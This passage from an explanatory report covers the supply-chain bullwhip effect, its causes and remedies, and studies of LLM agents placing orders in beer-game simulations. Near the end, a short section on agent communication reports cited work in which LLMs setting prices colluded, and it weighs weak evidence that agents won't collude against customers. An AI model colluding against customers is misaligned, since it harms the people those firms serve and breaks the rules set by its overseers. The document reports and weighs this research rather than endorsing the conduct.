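Two forecasting methods can also be equally accurate for a shop but affect its supplier very differently. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a textbook chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, compares the moving average with exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight than older ones. If exponential smoothing has the same forecast error as a four-week moving average, the variance of the shop's orders is at least 3.4 times the variance of demand with exponential smoothing and at least 2.5 times with the moving average. A shop that chose its software by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the moving average, even though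 it is better for the supplier.

The chapter also finds that shops order more erratically when their forecasts allow for a trend, even if the data have none. A machine-learning model that fits patterns to chance changes in sales could well have the same effect.

Some of this amplification is a sensible response to real changes in demand. Lee and colleagues analysed a shop whose busy weeks tend to follow one another, and which knows exactly how strong this tendency is. If half of any rise in sales carries over to the next week, a quarter to the week after, and so on, then a jump in sales from 100 cases to 120 means the shop should expect 10 extra sales next week and 5 the week after. It therefore orders 135 cases, 120 to replace what it sold and 15 to raise its stock target. By their formula, its orders then have about 2.3 times the variance of its sales. Better forecasting would not remove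 these swings, because the shop's forecasts are already as good as possible and it is minimising its own costs.

Having many shops doesn't stop orders from varying more than sales either. Chen and colleagues show that if all the shops use the same average and the same target rule, the bound on the ratio is the same for their combined orders as for a single shop's. Differences between the shops' customers make total sales steadier relative to their size, but the rule still enlarges the remaining variation.

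### Sharing customer data

The supplier has the same problem as the shop, but with more erratic data. Suppose it also forecasts by averaging the last four weeks of orders and keeps two weeks of forecast demand in stock. After the shop orders 130 cases, the supplier's average rises by 7.5 and its stock target by 15, so it orders 145. If the shop shared its sales figures, the supplier would know that average customer demand had risen by only 5, so it would raise its target by 10 and order 140.

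| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Supplier orders without sales data | Supplier orders with sales data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 130 | 145 | 140 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| 6 to 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 105 | 100 |

With shared sales data, the general formula for the supplier's orders uses the sum of the two lead times. Here that sum is 4, which gives a ratio of 5. Without shared data, the ratio is at least 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. That is a lower bound, and the orders in the table imply a ratio of about 7.4. The gap grows further up the chain:

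| Firm | Ratio with shared sales data | Ratio without it (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Supplier | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Supplier's supplier | 8.5 | 15.6 |
| Factory | 13.0 | 39.1 |

Sharing data therefore helps firms far from the customer most, but it does not eliminate the order swings, because every firm still changes its target whenever the shared forecast changes. In this example, a steadier forecast would help the supplier more than sharing data would. If the shop and the supplier both used ten-week averages without sharing data, the supplier's ratio would be about 2.3.

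Even firms that see the same data may forecast differently. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that one firm could do the forecasting and ordering for the others. Procter & Gamble did this for the nappies it supplied to Wal-Mart.

### Orders that arrive together

Batching can cause larger swings than any of these forecasts. Suppose 20 shops each sell about 100 cases a week, with a standard deviation of 20, and each orders once every four weeks. The supplier receives orders for 2,000 cases a week on average. Lee and colleagues' formulas give the standard deviation of its weekly total:

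| When the shops order | Standard deviation of total orders |
|---|---|
| Five shops each week | 89 cases |
| Each shop in a week chosen at random | 780 cases |
| All 20 shops in the same week | 3,465 cases |

In the worst case the supplier gets orders for about 8,000 cases in one week and none for the next three. Some manufacturers see a pattern close to this. Many companies run their planning software once a month, at about the same time, and some suppliers receive over 70 per cent of a month's orders in its last week. A supplier can avoid most of the problem without anyone changing a forecast, by giving each shop its own ordering day.

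Manufacturers cause some of the swings by offering discounts. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that distributors in the 1990s bought ahead of their needs in 80 per cent of their transactions with grocery manufacturers, usually because the price was good. A constant low price removes the reason to buy ahead, although some shops resisted when Procter & Gamble tried it.

### When fear of a shortage creates one

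Shortage gaming, in which buyers order more than they need because they expect a shortage, can make forecasts self-fulfilling. Suppose ten shops need 70 cases each and their supplier has exactly 700, enough for all of them. If orders exceed supply, the supplier fills the same fraction of every order. A rumour spreads that the supplier will fill only half of each order, so each shop orders 140 cases to be sure of getting 70. The supplier receives orders for 1,400 cases and can fill only half of each, which makes the rumour true.

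A rumour that the supplier would fill a third or a tenth of each order would have come true in the same way. This is the extreme case from the first section, where the response function has a slope of 1 and every forecast is correct.

If there is a small real shortage, the shops forecast that they will receive a smaller and smaller share of their orders. Suppose ten shops need 700 cases in total, but the supplier has only 630. The shops order 700 and receive 90 per cent of that. Next time they expect 90 per cent, so they order 778 and receive 81 per cent. Their orders then rise to 864 and 960, although they still need only 700. Each shop gets 63 cases every time, so nobody gains from the larger orders, but a shop that ordered only what it needed would get less than its rivals. Lee and colleagues prove that ordering too much is the rational choice for every shop under this kind of rationing.

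The manufacturer can't easily tell these inflated orders from real demand. When Hewlett-Packard ran short of its LaserJet III printer and rationed it, orders surged. Once HP could supply the printers freely, many resellers cancelled, and the company lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity. Motorola couldn't meet demand for mobile phones at Christmas in 1992 and 1993, so distributors ordered far too many in late 1994. Motorola reported record earnings for that quarter, but its shares fell almost 10 per cent when investors learned that the phones were still in the distributors' warehouses.

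The best-known case is Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment. In April 2001, Cisco said that demand had exceeded its expectations throughout most of 2000. It had stockpiled components because of earlier shortages, basing its purchases on demand forecasts, and demand then dropped suddenly. In its annual accounts, Cisco (2001) reported a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, which it later reduced by $187 million.

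Some of that demand was probably not real. MHL News reports that customers tired of waiting ordered the same equipment from several distributors, then cancelled the duplicates. Erica Plambeck, an operations researcher at Stanford, argues that Cisco counted duplicate orders as demand and would have lost much less if it had recognised them. In one example from a model she built with Mor Armony, a manufacturer that makes this mistake ends up with 20 per cent too much capacity. It also mistakes the cancellations for a sign that customers won't wait, which seems to justify still more capacity.

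If Plambeck is right, customers who expected delays placed duplicate orders, which made the queue longer and their forecasts self-fulfilling. Cisco's forecast of high demand was partly self-defeating, because making more equipment would have shortened the wait and removed the reason for duplicate orders. Cisco was learning from data that its own supply decisions had influenced, like the airline whose full-fare sales depended on how many seats it held back.

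However, the case doesn't show how much of the loss came from duplicate orders. Spending on technology collapsed in 2001, and an ordinary forecasting error could also have left Cisco with too many components. Further up the chain, the chipmaker Altera, which sold mainly to communications companies, wrote off $115 million of inventory after its customers' demand fell, according to the magazine CFO.

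Suppliers can prevent shortage gaming by changing how they ration. General Motors divided scarce cars among its dealers according to their past sales, so a dealer gained nothing by ordering more than it needed. Limits on cancellations also help. In one common type of contract, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and the last forecast is a binding order. Publishing stock levels can stop a false rumour of a shortage, but in a real shortage the shops would still compete for goods.

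### People who forget what they have ordered

The firms in Lee and colleagues' model all make rational decisions. Earlier researchers had blamed order swings on human error, based on experiments with the "beer game", in which four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each player sees only the orders from the next firm down the chain and decides how much to order from the next firm up. Goods take several weeks to arrive, and the players try to keep down the total cost of unsold stock and late deliveries.

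*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, revised 1989) describes a version of the game in which customers buy four cases a week and then switch to eight, without the players knowing in advance. This single increase set off large swings in orders, and the swings were larger closer to the brewery. Most players blamed the customers, although the players' own orders had caused the swings.

Sterman found that the players' orders fitted a simple rule:

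order = expected sales + a × (desired stock − actual stock) + b × (desired goods on order − actual goods on order)

The numbers a and b measure how strongly a player reacts to each gap. Players typically gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a wholesaler is 20 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If it ignores the orders it has already placed, it will order 20 extra cases in each of those four weeks and end up with 60 too many.

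Lee and colleagues accepted that this happens, but pointed out that Sterman's players did not know how demand would behave. The players could reasonably treat a large order as a sign of more to come, and that alone would cause a bullwhip effect.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They told the players that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on a board throughout the game, so the players had nothing to learn about customer demand. Prices were constant, there was no fee for ordering, and the factory had unlimited capacity. All four of Lee and colleagues' causes were absent, so a rational team would have set fixed inventory targets and passed each week's demand up the chain unchanged.

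Eleven teams, made up of 44 business students, played 48 weeks of the game. Each week, a case in stock cost 50 cents and a case owed to a customer cost a dollar. Each student received $5 plus up to $20, depending on the team's total cost. Order swings still grew towards the factory, and the students again gave too little weight to goods on order. Five teams from a logistics association, including some people who already knew the game, had similar results in an informal, unpaid session.

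In a second study, another 44 students could see the stock levels of every firm in the chain. The swings became smaller but did not disappear. Players far from the customer benefited most, apparently because they could see when the firms below them were about to need more stock. The students still didn't fully account for what they had already ordered. The reduced but persistent swings match the mathematics of shared sales data, although here they came from human error.

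Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated this comparison at two American universities as part of a project that retested ten well-known experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports that the project's results agreed with the original findings.

Orders sometimes vary more at the shop's end of the chain than at the factory's. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) cites an experiment where this happened when the factory's capacity fell at random and some players overreacted. In another experiment, telling the players about a factory stoppage as soon as it began reduced both the swings and the costs.

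Croson and Donohue's experiment shows that human error is enough to cause a bullwhip effect, but not how much of the effect in real companies comes from it. Conventional ordering software removes this error because its order-up-to rule counts all outstanding orders, but it doesn't remove the swings that come from updating the forecast. LLM agents can make the same mistake as people, as the next section explains.

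### Why company data seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues cite studies of national statistics from the 1980s in which production varied more than sales, as in the beer game. Economists had long expected the opposite from real firms, because a factory can save money by producing at a steady rate and letting its stock absorb changes in demand.

Later studies measured different things, so their seemingly conflicting results can both be true. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt found in 2007 that many American industries smoothed demand instead of amplifying it, while Bray and Mendelson found in 2012 that most companies amplified it.

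One difference is that Cachon and colleagues' main comparison included predictable seasonal changes, whereas Bray and Mendelson removed them. Suppose a toymaker's sales have a variance of 100, of which 90 comes from Christmas and 10 from surprises. Building up stock in the summer cuts the seasonal variance of its production to 40, but overreacting to surprises doubles the variance they cause to 20. Its production has a total variance of 60, so the toymaker appears to smooth demand. With the seasons removed, its production has twice the variance of its sales, so it amplifies demand.

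The other difference is that industry totals can hide the swings of individual firms. In the batching example, each shop orders 400 cases one week and nothing for the next three. If the shops stagger their orders so that five order each week, their combined orders vary no more than their combined sales. A researcher with only the totals would miss the very large bullwhip effect at each shop.

The figure that matters depends on who has to deal with the swings. A supplier should look at the total orders it receives, whether they come from one customer or 20. Removing seasonal swings makes sense for judging how firms respond to surprises, which is where a forecast's influence would appear, but a factory deciding how many machines to buy needs to include them.

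### Steadier orders and emptier shelves

A shop can also reduce the swings directly by correcting only part of any gap between its stock and its target. This is order smoothing, and it works like the cautious forecaster in the first section who moved only half way to the latest outcome. Suppose the shop knows its average weekly sales. Each week it orders that amount, plus a fraction b of whatever else it would need to reach its target. It leaves the rest of the gap for later weeks. If sales in different weeks are independent, this gives

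order variance / demand variance = b/(2 − b)

stock variance / demand variance = L + (1 − b)²/[b(2 − b)]

A smaller b makes orders steadier but stock more variable. The table applies these formulas to a shop whose weekly sales have a standard deviation of 10 cases, assuming L = 2 and normally distributed demand.

| Share of the gap corrected each week | Standard deviation of orders | Safety stock needed to avoid shortages in 95% of weeks | Weeks without a shortage if safety stock stays at 23 |
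|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0 | 23 | 95% |
| Half | 5.8 | 25 | 94% |
| A fifth | 3.3 | 32 | 88% |
| A tenth | 2.3 | 41 | 82% |

Correcting half the gap makes the shop's orders over 40 per cent steadier and requires only two more cases of safety stock. Correcting a tenth of the gap makes the orders steadier still, but the shop must either hold nearly twice as much safety stock or run out more than three times as often. Slow correction has a bigger drawback if average demand can change, because the shop will be short for longer after a lasting rise in sales.

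Steadier orders do not always lower costs. Chen and Samroengraja (2004), in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, compared shops that order at fixed intervals with shops that order a fixed quantity whenever their stock falls to a set level. Ordering at fixed intervals often made total orders much less volatile, but in many of their examples the whole chain's costs were lower with fixed quantities. A company that judged its ordering software only by how steady the orders were could pay more as a result.

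When a shop smooths its orders, it pays for extra stock or loses sales, while its supplier saves on overtime and spare capacity. A shop that minimises its own costs will therefore smooth too little unless the supplier shares the savings, for example by offering a lower price for steady orders.

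## Whether AI ordering agents calm or worsen those swings

Conventional ordering software keeps track of every outstanding order, but it can't read a supplier's email or a storm warning. An LLM agent can read both and adjust its orders immediately. If every firm in a supply chain used one, the firms might coordinate much faster than people do. Researchers have tested this mainly by having LLM agents play the beer game.

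The most encouraging results come from *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put an LLM agent in each role for 25 weeks and compared the chain's total cost with that of more than 100 students who had played the same game at Georgia Tech. Chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 33 per cent less than the students' chains, and those run by Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cost 77 per cent less. With a spending limit, shared demand data and better instructions, the best set-up saved up to 80 per cent. Without this help, chains run by an older model, GPT-4o mini, cost about twice as much as the students' chains.

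These are averages, and single runs differed a lot. The table covers 30 runs of each set-up.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

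The customers, rules and instructions were the same in every run. A company that used GPT-5 mini could therefore pay more than twice the average cost through bad luck alone.

### Swings that do not come from customers

The usual measure of the bullwhip effect follows one run and compares how much each firm's orders vary from week to week. Long and colleagues instead pick one week and compare the orders that a firm placed in that week across all 30 runs. For firm k in week t, they calculate

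variance of firm k's order across runs / variance of its customer's order across runs

A ratio above 1 means the differences between runs grow as orders pass up the chain. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip", and also use the term when a single firm's orders differ more between runs as the weeks go by. Both happened with Qwen-3 4B. The shop's orders were nearly the same in every run, but the distributor's and factory's differed widely, especially in later weeks. The differences remained when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents were creating swings even without changes in demand.

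When demand does vary, the total variance of a firm's orders has two parts:

Var(order) = Var(average order for each demand path) + average of Var(order, given the demand path)

Suppose a factory orders 8 cases on average if demand follows one path and 12 if it follows another, and both paths are equally likely. On either path, its orders vary between runs with a variance of 9. The difference between the two averages adds a variance of 4, for a total of 13. Sharing customer data or smoothing the forecast mainly reduces the 4, while the 9 comes from the agents.

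In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) found an even larger spread when she repeated some games. Her supply chain had four companies, each game lasted 12 periods, and in half of the games a fire stopped the supplier's production. When she used GPT-6 Luna with the same customers and the same fire, the factory's orders had 7 times the variance of customer demand in one run and 113 times in another. One set of runs suggested that the fire made the factory's swings about six times as large, but the other suggested that it made almost no difference. Amar used only three demand sequences and concluded that claims about how a model responds to a disruption need many more.

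Technical faults also produced some of the apparent decisions. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. A company's software could easily make the same mistake with a live agent, and its supplier would see a sudden drop in demand.

### What made the runs more alike

Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer removes some of the randomness in its orders but doesn't stop it from overreacting. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, and the runs still differed substantially. If the model gives two different orders almost equally often, the vote can go either way. An agent that overreacts to late deliveries or ignores goods on order then enlarges the difference in later weeks.

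A spending limit worked better. It stopped each agent from spending more than twice the value of total customer demand, which prevented panic orders after a shortage. The standard deviation of cost fell from 26 to 12 per cent of the average, and the highest cost fell by 45 per cent. The effect on average cost is less clear, because the paper gives a saving of 22 per cent in one place and 3 per cent in another. A company would have to set the limit without knowing future demand, and if the limit is too tight, the agent can't respond to a real increase.

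Training the model on the game produced the lowest costs. The researchers simulated groups of games with random demand. They compared the costs that followed each decision with the costs that followed the same firm's decisions in the same week of other games, then made the model more likely to choose the decisions that led to lower costs. They trained one model on all four roles and gave each firm its own copy.

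Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs left the chain worse off than no training. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain. But the successful version also judged each decision by the firm's own later costs, so the important difference seems to be that one model learned from every role. Using the same model everywhere is dangerous when it makes traders all sell at once, but it may help firms that have to interpret one another's orders.

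### A typhoon that may not arrive

A warning about supply gives agents a reason to order more even if customer demand hasn't changed. Joo and colleagues tested this in a chain where goods travel from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a shop. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50 per cent chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30. These probabilities are accurate. Orders take four days to arrive, so once the warning comes, the importer has only days 11 and 12 to order goods that will get through the port before any closure.

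A closure cuts off 12 units, three days' supply at 4 units a day. If a closure has a 50 per cent probability, the expected loss is 6 units, so a simple rule would have the importer add 6 units to its stock target. Across 1,000 simulated demand sequences, that was slightly too much. Adding 3 units worked best and lowered the chain's expected cost by about 1 per cent. When every firm added stock in response to the warning, costs rose however small the addition.

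Joo and colleagues ran four models on ten demand sequences, with and without warnings. The table shows how many extra units each chain ordered from day 11 to day 15 when the update reported that the storm was approaching. It also shows how the warning changed the chain's cost in each of the four possible cases. The costs of false alarms and missed warnings follow from the averages in the paper.

| Chain | Extra units ordered | Approaching, port closed | Approaching, port open (false alarm) | Turning away, port closed (missed warning) | Turning away, port open |
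|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, importer only | 14 | −25 | +26 | −28 | +20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13 | +10 | +29 | −5 | +28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 26 | +6 | +57 | +5 | +43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | +68 | +63 | +62 | +55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33 | +204 | +161 | +156 | +144 |

These chains cost about 590 to 1,050 with no warning and an open port. The warning raised the costs of the Opus and Sonnet chains on all ten sequences. The average increases for Terra and Sol were small enough to be due to chance.

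The update made little difference because the agents had already ordered most of their extra stock after the first warning and could not cancel it. When the storm turned away, the simple rule ordered about 2 fewer units than normal that day, while the Sonnet agents still ordered 5 more than normal. A false warning therefore cost each LLM chain about the same as a correct one, or somewhat less. Cases where the port stayed open accounted for 44 to 90 per cent of the total loss.

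The agents also stocked up in the wrong places. Under the simple rule, the shop and the wholesaler order nothing extra, since the port doesn't supply them directly. The shop run by Opus ordered about 6 extra units, and its wholesaler ordered about 10. Each firm then passed its extra demand to the next one up the chain.

### Whether the warning caused the shortage

A forecast of a shortage can fulfil itself if firms take stock from one another before supplies stop, although a forecast of a port closure can't, because orders don't cause typhoons. This happened in the Sonnet chain. As the storm approached and the port closed, the warning tripled the importer's backlog, from 64 to 191 unit-days (one unit-day is one unit delivered one day late). The wholesaler had ordered more before and during the closure, which emptied the importer's shelves. The importer couldn't catch up quickly because the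 port released only 5 units a day after it reopened.

The other three LLM chains lost money mainly by holding too much stock, and their backlogs fell, so the warning worsened the shortage in only one of the four. Conventional software could also worsen a shortage if every firm used it to stock up. In one such simulation, the shop's backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days while the importer's rose from 108 to 147.

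Sonnet's poor result came more from when its agents ordered than from how much they ordered in advance. They placed only 27 per cent of their extra orders in the first two days of the warning. From day 16 to day 19 they ordered 31 units more than they would have without a warning, while the other chains ordered less. Conventional rules that ordered as much extra stock before the closure lost at most 37 on average, compared with Sonnet's 169.

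Early warnings also led to stockpiling in *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of drug shortages in which LLM agents represent manufacturers, hospitals' buyers and the US drug regulator. When the regulator warned of possible shortages instead of waiting to confirm them, average stockpiling rose from 7.7 to 16.9 per cent, but total supply was largely unchanged because manufacturers were too uncertain about future demand to expand. In a separate test with GPT-4o, however, simulated shortages lasted 19 per cent longer than the real ones on average when the regulator made no announcements, and 4.5 per cent longer when it did.

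### Goods already on order

Joo and colleagues also estimated how much weight each agent gave to goods on order, which human players tend to neglect. A weight of 100 per cent means that a unit on order counts as much as one in stock. The Terra, Sol and Opus agents gave goods on order a weight of 47 to 90 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the people in Sterman's experiment. Sonnet's importer gave them a weight of 27 per cent and its wholesaler 13 per cent, while its shop and factory tended to order more when more goods were on the way. The agents did not take full account of goods on order even though every prompt stated how many there were.

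In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the same error in every team they tested. They compared two ordinary models with two longer-reasoning models from the same families, with 32 runs of 20 weeks for each set-up. The table shows results with and without information about the other firms' stock and backlogs.

| Model in all four roles | Cost | Cost with shared information | Order variance | Order variance with shared information |
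|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 39 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 487 | 407 | 29 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 567 | 412 | 31 | 14 |

Without shared information, the median order variance was between 12 and 23 for the LLMs. For people, it was 20 at one university and 31 at the other in the repeat of Croson and Donohue's experiment. The LLM chains also had far fewer extreme results.

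Better reasoning helped when all four agents had it. But one reasoning agent among three ordinary ones lowered its own firm's cost and raised the supply chain's total cost, unless its firm was the retailer. Jiang and colleagues call this self-interest. But their experiment asked each agent to minimise its own firm's cost, so the agents may only have been following instructions.

LLMs make other ordering mistakes. In Amar's games, DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 per cent of decisions, then ordered several periods' goods at once, although there was no fee for ordering. This batching caused much of the bullwhip effect in their chains. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested five older models on a one-period problem where the best order differs from average demand. If average demand were 100 and the best order 130, then by their measure GPT-4.1 would order 118, only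 about 60 per cent of the way from the average to the best order, and DeepSeek-V3 would move the wrong way, to 89. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not make this error, yet it had the largest order swings of the five in the beer game. Good decisions for a single firm are therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well in a chain.

The instructions given to agents also affect the size of the swings. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, told some agents to avoid running out of stock and others to balance the costs of shortages and surplus stock. The first group produced far larger swings. A company that tells its agent never to let a product run out may get the same result.

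### What information to share

Sharing information lowered costs for all four of Jiang and colleagues' models, by 9 to 27 per cent. But the prompt that revealed the other firms' stock also told the agents to make "globally optimal decisions", so some of the improvement may have come from the new goal. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock levels or goods on order helped little and often made the swings worse. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week helped more, cutting costs by 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B and about 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone.

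Zhao and colleagues found that sharing information reduced order swings, but GPT-4o reduced them by copying its partners' orders. Copying would keep orders steady even when a firm needed to change them.

The agents in Amar's games could also post public messages, and used well over half of them to share orders, stock levels or forecasts. With all three models, the variance of the retailer's orders was still 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the supplier's was 13 to 179 times. Fast communication is therefore not enough to prevent the bullwhip effect, although Joo and colleagues cite an experiment by Jannelli and colleagues in which agents that negotiated with one another did reduce it.

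Communication could also help agents collude against customers. Amar's rules banned side payments and agreements that hurt customers, and her keyword search found no proposals for side payments. This is weak evidence that agents won't collude, because the agents had been told that the game recorded rule-breaking and they had no way to transfer money. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two competing LLM suppliers that chose their output separately produced close to the amount that theory predicts without collusion. Amar cites work by Fish and colleagues in which LLMs that set prices did collude.

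### Agents, people and formulas

Newer models generally do better, but a model's age and size are poor predictors of its performance. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent in Long and colleagues' game, yet the much smaller Qwen-3 4B did better still. In normal weather, all four of Joo and colleagues' models placed steadier orders than their customers did, so there was no bullwhip effect on average. They did this partly by holding more stock. Their chains cost 4 to 77 per cent more than chains using the conventional order-up-to rule, though less than chains using a rule that imitates human players.

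Beating students is thus too low a standard for companies that already use ordering software. The conventional rule also beat the LLM agents in five of the six comparisons in Amar's games. The rule has an advantage in these simple settings, where demand follows a stable pattern and designers can tune the rule to that pattern. An agent could be more useful when a product is new or the important information is in words.

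Combining a language model with a standard ordering formula may work better than choosing one. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,320 ordering problems. The model scored 0.494 alone and 0.538 when it could see the formula's recommendation and override it. When the model only estimated demand and the formula placed the order, the score was 0.501, too close to 0.494 to show a clear gain. These results do not show how the combination would affect orders further up a supply chain.

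### What companies have reported

Evidence from real companies is much thinner. In *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025), staff of the Chinese retailer JD.com and academics say they have deployed an agent that breaks down planners' requests, uses or builds tools, and writes planning reports. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) claims that LLMs have improved productivity and efficiency in the supply chain of Microsoft's cloud business. Both describe tools that help people plan, and a more productive planner doesn't necessarily place steadier orders. Long and colleagues say most uses of LLMs in supply chains are still narrow tasks such as forecasting demand or deciding when to restock.

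A retailer could test an ordering agent at modest cost by assigning it a random half of its products and leaving the rest to its existing software. After a few months, it could compare the two halves on cost, shortages and the variance of orders relative to sales. The suppliers' records would matter just as much, because in the beer game experiments the swings were largest furthest from the customer.
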